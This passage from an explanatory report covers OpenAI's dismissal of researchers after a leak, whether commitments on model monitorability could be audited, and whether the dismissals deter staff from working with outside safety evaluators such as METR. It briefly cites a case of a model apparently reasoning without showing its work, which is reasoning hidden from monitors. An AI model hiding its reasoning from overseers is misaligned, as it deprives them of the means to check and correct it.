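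Competition law is also a greater obstacle to a ban than to publishing a measurement, because a court might treat a joint promise not to use a more powerful design much like an agreement to delay a launch. Companies that only publish a measurement can still build whatever they like. The EU's code of practice already requires a filing on monitorability to its AI Office, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

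Either version of the commitment would require outsiders to check how companies design their models. OpenAI was trying to protect this design information when it investigated the leak, and Anthropic excluded it from what its staff may share with METR. Unless companies made an exception for a small group of auditors, the public would have to trust each company's account of whether it was keeping its promise.

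### Whether the dismissals discourage joint work

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really happening. Both have an interest in portraying the dismissals as harmful, and Korbak's evidence is second-hand. Thezvi observed that current OpenAI staff had not commented publicly, which may reflect fear, loyalty or ordinary discretion.

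OpenAI replied that many of its researchers "already work" productively with outside safety organisations. It gave no figures, and the statement came about a week after the dismissals, so it mostly describes relationships formed before them. Better evidence came on 16 November, when the company announced its agreements with METR and three other evaluators. The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it did not end the relationship. thezvi reported that they still regarded the new terms as a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access.

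The agreements show that OpenAI still permits formal collaboration, but not whether its employees speak as freely as before. Someone assigned to work with METR has a manager's approval and a defined task. An employee who wants to send a rough idea to a friend at Anthropic has neither, although many joint papers probably start that way. If she thought each such contact had a 1% chance of getting her fired, she would put the risk from 50 contacts at about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

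The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI was right to make them. Employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conduct to avoid, so the cautious choice is to avoid outsiders altogether. OpenAI could reduce the problem without discussing the individual cases by publishing rules on which contacts and channels it allows. The evaluators now working at the company could help establish how serious the problem is by reporting how many employees declined to speak to them.
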